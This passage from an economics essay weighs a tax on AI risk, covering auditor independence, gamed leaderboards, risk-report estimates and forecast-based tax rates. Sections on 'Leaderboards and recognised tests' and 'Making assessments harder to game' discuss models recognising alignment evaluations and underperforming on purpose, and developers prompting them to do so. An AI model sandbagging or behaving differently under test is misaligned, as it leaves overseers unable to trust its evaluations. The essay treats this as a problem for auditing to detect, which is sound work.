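An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more hope for outside assessment. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports and could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, but factories could still choose among auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

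For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to put a random half of 473 factories under new rules for two years.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated | 45,000 rupees on average |
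| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A higher fee, in the second year |

Under the usual rules, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors. The factories also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the heaviest penalties.

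Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. For instance, a factory could still bribe a randomly chosen auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. The auditors' pay came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether factories would accept paying into a pool themselves.

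A second team could repeat the measurements by visiting the same chimney a few days later with the same equipment. A second team can also rerun a capability test, but it can only offer another opinion on the chance that a model escapes human control.

### Leaderboards and recognised tests

AI developers already compete for good scores, though they do not yet pay tax on them. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site let developers test several versions and publish only the results they liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

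Some of the advantage is luck. If 27 equally good versions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that owed tax on its score would prefer to report the lowest, which would be about 20 points too low. Officials could prevent this fairly easily by running the official test themselves and counting every attempt.

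Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not show that the suspicion changed its behaviour. But assessors learn little about a model's usual behaviour if it suspects a test, just as police learn little about a driver's usual speed if the driver has seen the police car.

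A model's ability to recognize a test is a bigger problem for estimates of risk than for simple measures of skill, because the model can behave well during the test but can't solve problems beyond its ability. It can also deliberately fail at problems it could solve. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research, says that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. The finding about prompted models matters more for a tax, because the tax would give developers a financial reason to prompt their models to underperform.

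### An estimate just below two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of its research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided automation is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a statement that exceeding two was plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk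 Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

Analysts can honestly reach very different estimates from the same data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If a tax charged $100 million for each multiple of acceleration above 1, pro rata, the central estimate would produce a bill of $90 million, but the range would run from $10 million to $190 million. A company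 could end up near the bottom of that range without falsifying anything, by choosing methods that lower its bill, which is roughly what the German banks seem to have done.

Outsiders could not easily check the choice either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern. A tax agency could insist on seeing everything, but competitors and the public would still have to trust its figure, and a developer that thought it had paid too much could not compare its treatment with that of other developers.

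### When a low score pays

A capability tax would give developers a reason to want low official scores. They now want high scores because these attract customers, investors and staff. They would still want a reputation for capable models under the tax, and there is reason to hope that this conflict would keep them honest. A company that told officials its model scored 140 and told customers it scored 150 would risk an investigation.

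The car test had no such protection, because a low fuel-consumption rating pleased both buyers and regulators. The German banks are a closer parallel. They wanted to report low risk to the supervisor but still charge borrowers for the real risk, and the interest rates they charged later helped economists expose the understatement. But the rates did not prevent it, and it was still happening when the study's data ended in 2012.

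A law could strengthen the conflict by making developers use the official score in all their advertising, much as European carmakers had to use the official fuel rating. Suppose each point is worth $3 million in extra sales. If the tax is $1 million a point, the developer still wants a high score and will keep inflating it, though with a weaker motive. If the tax is $5 million a point, it wants a low score. Only a tax near $3 million would leave it little reason to game the score in either direction, and that might not be close to the right tax for the harm.

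Customers can also judge a model by using it, so a developer could accept an unimpressive official score and attract them through free trials and word of mouth. Officials would then have to show that the model customers liked was better than the one they had tested, which is possible but much harder than comparing two published numbers.

The conflict is weakest for the abilities that matter most. No developer advertises how well its model can help someone make a pathogen, so a low score on a test of that ability doesn't lose it any sales. Hacking is a partial exception, because security companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in software. If a developer uses a model only for its own research, a low score doesn't affect sales because the model has no customers.

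There is hardly any conflict over estimated risk, since customers, investors and officials would all prefer a low figure. Developers sometimes talk up the dangers of their technology, as Faivre and Cen point out, but a company can call AI in general dangerous while claiming that its own safeguards are excellent. The main protection against understated risk may come from securities law. A company that plans to sell shares can get into serious trouble for hiding a material risk from investors, which gives it a reason to disclose risks it would rather not report to a tax office.

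### Making assessments harder to game

Today's AI assessors have less protection from their clients than Gujarat's auditors had even under the usual rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms. An assessor who publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and METR expected different terms in future. But a company that behaves well when it has little to lose might use such a veto if $50 million depended on the result.

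Private tests, whose questions developers never see in advance, are the usual remedy for inflated scores. They would help less with a tax, because a developer that wants a low score doesn't need to prepare for particular questions. Hiding that a test is taking place would be more useful. Officials could buy access like any other customer and test the model that people use, much as the Gujarat teams arrived unannounced. This is harder if the model can recognise tests, and impossible if the developer doesn't sell access to it.

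Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient assessors. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on assessing the safety of advanced AI. In a field this small, the same assessors and developers would keep meeting, and an assessor might hope for a job at the company under review. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between assessment organisations and developers.

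Paying assessors from a common pool would be cheap. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Even at $10,000 per person per week, that is about $275,000, less than 1% of the $48 million a year difference between the careful and lax developers' risk taxes. A levy on developers could pay for several independent assessments of each model. Brundage and colleagues list such pools among the options, along with payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper doesn't yet recommend any one option because there is so little evidence on how well each works.

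Penalties work when officials can prove that a number is false. Suppose a developer lowers its score by five points and saves $5 million. If officials recheck one score in five and detect half of the false ones, they catch one false score in ten, so the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter this. Large developers could pay that. But if a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and an assessor puts it at one in 100, officials can't prove by rechecking that the developer lied, so a fine of any size would deter very little.

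Bank regulators eventually limited how much a bank could save by using its own risk models. Under the later Basel III rules, those models cannot reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. An AI tax could have a similar floor based on training compute. In the earlier example, both developers would owe $50 million under a compute tax, so neither could get its risk tax below $36.25 million by submitting a low estimate. But the floor would also limit how much a developer could save through real safeguards, since the careful developer, whose model was expected to do $6 million of harm, would still owe $36.25 million.

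Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Current audits provide the lowest. A capability tax of a few million dollars might be safe to try with current audits, since a developer that cheated would risk its reputation for a small saving. A tax large enough to change which models companies build would reward deception that auditors can't yet rule out.

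### Finding out whether the remedies are enough

Researchers could test the remedies before any government collected a tax. One group would receive models whose abilities were already known and earn a prize for getting low official scores while keeping the models useful. Assessors with different levels of access would try to identify the altered models. AISI ran a similar auditing game in 2025, comparing ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. A version with substantial prizes would show whether detection works against people who are trying hard to avoid it. The results could stay confidential so that developers could not use them as a guide.

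A second experiment could measure the effect of each part of the Gujarat package separately. Governments and large companies already buy thousands of assessments of ordinary AI products, such as tools for screening job applicants. They could randomly vary who chose the assessor, who paid and how often a second team repeated the assessment. If repeat assessments produced most of the improvement, the shortage of independent AI assessors would matter less. If random assignment was essential, a tax might have to wait until there were more independent assessors.

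Once a small tax existed, officials would need a record of how models perform in ordinary use, equivalent to the Dutch fuel cards. With customers' permission, they could randomly sample the tasks given to each model and compare its success rate with the rate predicted from its official score. A gap that stayed the same as the tax rose would be good evidence that the score would remain reliable under a higher tax. If the gap grew with the tax, developers would probably be gaming the score.

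The best available check on risk estimates is to test them against harms that happen often. Assessors could forecast the next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud and ransomware, and officials could pay them for accuracy, as in Gujarat's second year. After several years, the results would show which assessors consistently underestimated those losses, and whether the ones developers paid directly did so more than the others. The results would be only weak evidence of how well the same assessors estimate the risk of rarer and larger disasters.

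## Whether a tax rate on AI risk can be estimated

Even honest assessors who saw everything a developer had would only supply evidence. Officials who wanted a corrective tax would still have to turn that evidence into a rate and defend it. Pricing to a target avoids this step, while insurers would still turn evidence into a rate, but privately.

### From one in a million to one in 100

For a catastrophe, the calculation is

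rate = (added probability of catastrophe × loss) ÷ units of the base

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, taxed per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, has 100 million taxable units. If the run raises the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the tax rate is $1 per unit, the same as in the earlier examples. But one in 10,000 is a guess, and other guesses give very different taxes.

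| Added probability | Expected harm | Rate per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | Tax as a share of compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $0.01 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $0.10 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 | 5 times |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 | 50 times |

The last column assumes a computing cost of $2 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, renting an H100, a common Nvidia training chip, cost $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised price. If the chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, those prices come to $1.90 to $2.45 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. At $2, the run would cost around $200 million, well above Heim and Koessler's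 2024 figure of $70 million. Newer chips may not be cheaper per operation. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), a B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, so it would have to do about three and a half times the work of an H100 to match the lower October price.

A developer would hardly notice a tax of $1 million on a $200 million training run, but a tax of $10 billion would stop the run unless the developer expected the model to be enormously profitable.

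The loss is as uncertain as the probability. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and the tax on a run that added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, or 400 times the cost of the run's computing. If the added chance were one in 100, the tax would be $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

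The $10 million figure reflects how much people would pay to reduce small risks. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The $80 billion tax is therefore $10 for every person on Earth. Most people are much poorer than Americans and would pay less, but even at $1 million a life the tax would be $8 billion. Neither tax figure includes the value of future generations.

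### Forecasts of the total risk

The best-known forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict rare or distant events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. The participants included experts on various threats and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at about 2%, and the median expert at 12%.

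The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in the spring of 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. With the same loss and tax base, the first figure gives a tax about 170 times as high as the second.

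Past accuracy does not show whether to believe experts or superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful for a tax, because it shows how experts' risk estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

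The difference is 8 percentage points. If 1,000 large training runs separated the two scenarios, the average run would add 0.008 points, or 8 in 100,000. The expected harm per run would be $80 million if the loss is $1 trillion, or $640 billion if the loss is 800 million lives valued at $10 million each. The number of runs is invented, and the forecasts don't prove that faster progress would cause the whole difference. For instance, a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation.

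### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but that each year of using it has a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ 10%

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is roughly 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If *δ* is 1%, the left side is 6%, so people should use the AI. If *δ* is 2%, the left side is 12%, and they should stop at once. Jones describes both values of *δ* as "completely made up".

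As people get richer, they have more to lose and *v* rises, so at some point they should stop using the AI even if *δ* is only 1%. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years. By then they would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survived, would be 55 times as rich. If *γ* is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk.

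In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the AI, which raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve death rates. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| *γ* | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they offset the risk of death directly, while extra consumption soon adds little. When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Giving more weight to the future lowers that limit to 3.1%. But if AI also halves death rates, the limit is 30%, and giving more weight to the future raises it to 91%.

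The models leave out some important choices. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends Jones's work, adds the option to pause AI while people work on safety, and allows for economic growth without advanced AI. If the economy can grow without advanced AI, the case for accepting a high risk is weaker.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, which is more than US GDP per person ($85,000). Jones adds that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

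The main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care nothing for future generations. If the risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of spending is worth about $3 in the main case. If the risk were only 0.1%, the first dollar would be worth 30 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

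Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including an extinction risk from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who commented on Jones's paper at a conference, put American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's main case would spend about 16 times as much on safety as on AI itself. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari praises the paper for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data, but asks what the money would buy and what exactly the externality is. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree with Jones that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing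 catastrophes.

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research, but the models don't give a rate for such a tax. The best amount to spend depends on how much risk the money can remove, whereas a corrective tax depends on how much risk a run adds. If safety research were useless, the best amount to spend on it under Jones's formula would be zero, but the right tax on a dangerous run would be no lower.

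An earlier and much rougher attempt, in a post on an online forum, has a similar problem. It started from a 2017 guess that $10 million of extra funding could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI, so $1 billion would remove all of it. The post divided this among 20,000 AI researchers and arrived at a tax of $45,000 per researcher per year. An even split would be $50,000, and it is unclear why a single sum should become a yearly charge. The figure measures what it might cost to remove the risk, so it would be the same whether the catastrophe cost $1 trillion or killed everyone.

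### Why marginal damage is harder to estimate

The rate formula spreads the expected harm evenly over a run, but risk may not rise evenly with compute. Suppose a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP adds a one-in-10,000 chance. The first half of the larger run adds $10 million of expected harm and the second half adds $90 million. The right rates are therefore $0.20 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for the first half and $1.80 for the second, whereas the formula gives $1 for the whole run.

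The harm also depends on what other developers have already done. Each identical car adds the same amount of carbon dioxide, so every driver can fairly pay the same rate. But the first model that can guide someone through making a pathogen may add far more danger than the tenth. Suppose the first adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and each of the next nine adds a one-in-100,000 chance. The first developer should owe $1 billion and the others $10 million each. If all ten training runs use the same amount of compute, a single tax rate on compute that collects the right total would charge each developer $109 million. That is about a ninth of what the first should pay and about 11 times what each of the others should.

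A government could charge only for the amount by which a model exceeds the best existing one. That would give developers a reason to let somebody else go first, which might slow the whole industry. But a follower may add most of the danger if it publishes its model's weights while the first developer keeps its own model behind a monitored service. Followers may also pressure the leader to release its next model before it is safe.

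A tax that stops one developer may only delay the harm. Suppose a new capability brings a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, regardless of when it is developed, and the leading developer is a year ahead of its closest competitor. The expected harm is $10 billion, but if the leading developer cancels its training run, the same risk arrives a year later. At a discount rate of 2%, that delay is worth about $200 million. If researchers used the extra year to lower the chance to 0.8%, the delay would be worth about $2.2 billion. So the marginal damage depends on how far behind the competitors are and on what people do with the extra time.

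Officials would also have to subtract some of the benefits from the harm. Jones counts all the benefits in his first paper, because the question there is whether society should go ahead. A corrective tax should subtract only the benefits that the developer is not paid for, because its revenue already gives it a reason to build the model. Suppose a model does $10 billion of expected harm, earns its developer $3 billion, and leads to medical discoveries worth $8 billion to people who pay the developer nothing. The right tax is $2 billion. If the discoveries were worth $12 billion, the right policy would be a $2 billion subsidy, and Albrecht suggested that a subsidy might be right for computing in general. Estimates of the benefits are likely to be almost as uncertain as estimates of the harm, so officials might not know whether to tax a model or subsidize it.

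### The charge of false precision

In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck argued that the models used to price carbon emissions are close to useless for setting policy. Modellers have to invent important inputs, such as the damage from extreme warming, and can get almost any result by choosing them. He thought the equations create an illusion of knowledge and precision.

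Jones's results are open to the same objection. In the first model, raising an invented risk from 1% to 2% a year can change the advice from 40 years of rapid growth to an immediate stop. The 2025 paper gives its 15.8% figure to three digits even though it depends on a guess that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

Jones acknowledges this and says the earlier paper is meant to show which assumptions matter, not to give an exact answer. That is a reasonable use of a model, but to set a tax, officials would have to choose one number from the range. A developer that owed $10 billion could then ask a court why it did not owe $1 million.

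The expected harm from AI may not be finite. Martin Weitzman pointed out that expected loss has no limit if the probability of very bad outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a one in 1,000 chance, and each loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. Each step then adds $1 billion to the expected harm. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, at $10 million each, would end the sum after five steps, at $5 billion, but the tax would then depend on a decision to give future generations no value.

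Pindyck thought a modest carbon tax was a sensible start, even though nobody could calculate the right rate.

### Why a rough rate may still be better than none

Having no tax amounts to setting the rate at zero, and officials would have to defend that rate too. In the simple model from the section on compute, where developers cut back in proportion to the tax, any tax below twice the harm does more good than no tax. (The factory's $95 tax on $45 of harm was just over that limit.) A tax of $100 million on a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be better than no tax if the run did more than $50 million of expected harm. A run would do that much if it raised the probability of a $1 trillion loss by more than one in 20,000.

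A low rate can also do a lot of good, because it prompts the cheapest reductions first. In the same model, a tax equal to a tenth of the harm achieves 19% of the benefit of the ideal tax. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government that lacks information can deliberately set the rate too low, which limits the distortion and still raises revenue. But if the harm is $10 billion, a $1 million tax achieves only 0.02% of the possible benefit.

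Averaging the estimates is of limited help because the result depends heavily on the highest one. If the five probabilities in the first table are equally likely, the average expected harm is about $2.2 billion, which gives a rate of $22 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. In the simple model, this is the best single rate on average, but only because it does so much good in the fifth case. In the other four, it is more than twice the harm, so it would probably turn out to be worse than no tax. If officials lowered the weight on the fifth case from 20% to 2% and shared the difference equally among the others, the rate would fall to about $4.70. Most of the argument over the tax would therefore be about how much weight to give the most worried experts.

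Officials could instead report a break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which a given tax is exactly right. For a tax of $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP on a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the break-even probability is one in 10,000 if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and about one in 800 million if it would kill everyone alive. Legislators could then judge whether the true chance is higher or lower, which is easier than estimating it. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, where the chance of an attack is similarly hard to estimate.

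The method works best when nearly everyone's estimate of the risk is on the same side of the break-even probability. Jones's limits on acceptable risk are also break-even probabilities, and his limit for faster growth with a *γ* of 2 is 4.9%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate was below that and the median expert's was above it. The comparison is loose, because the tournament asked about the deaths of more than 10% of people and Jones's model is about extinction. A break-even figure would therefore clarify the disagreement but not resolve it.

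### Pricing narrower harms first

A government could begin with harms that forecasters can describe in more detail. In July 2025 the institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

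If each life is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths are a $1 trillion loss. The ability to help non-experts would add at least $9.5 billion a year in expected harm without the extra protections, and $1 billion with them. A tax on estimated risk could reward developers for only part of that difference, because they could not take credit for the screening.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates expected deaths from one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people who could make the virus by the chance that they would try, avoid being stopped, and start an epidemic, and then by the likely number of deaths. If future AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus like influenza and also helped them plan the attack, and there were no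 new safeguards, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion.

If one run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP were responsible for all of that, the rate would be $1,000 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, ten times the highest rate in the first table. Even this narrow harm is very hard to price, because the 90% range for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000 instead of 14,000, which would halve the tax.

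Cybercrime is a better place to start than catastrophe, because the forecast ranges are far narrower and officials can check the forecasts every year. Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a difference of $24 billion, although the experts saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

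If investigators could trace 5% of the added losses to one developer's models, the developer would owe $1.2 billion. Tracing losses would be difficult, as it is in lawsuits, and the FBI's figures leave out unreported crimes. A tax on cybercrime alone would also miss the worst dangers, and might lead developers to move safety staff from preventing biological harms to preventing hacking. But it would give officials practice in setting a rate before they tried to set one for harms that have never happened.

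### What evidence would narrow the range

Experiments can change people's estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those who could use mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group.

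Forecasters then lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. If such an outbreak would cause a $1 trillion loss, that change reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. The result is weak evidence about today's much more capable models, so researchers would need to repeat the trial regularly. The forecasters expected to raise their median to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

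Trials like this mostly measure how much AI adds to one kind of danger. To estimate marginal damage, researchers would also need to know how quickly competitors match a new ability, and whether harm rises mainly when the first model with that ability appears or as others gain the same ability. Cybercrime could provide some evidence if investigators recorded which models attackers used and when each model became available.

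Forecasters could also answer questions closer to the ones a tax depends on. Most have estimated the total risk by some date, but they could instead estimate how the risk would change if one developer cancelled its next run, if every developer waited six months, or if a model's weights became public. The biosecurity survey shows that experts can answer conditional questions of this kind, although they judged timing poorly. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

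For existential catastrophe, the range may stay wide for years. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hopes that questions resolving in 2030 will show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on the long-term risks. But in the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters, one of the most informative questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.
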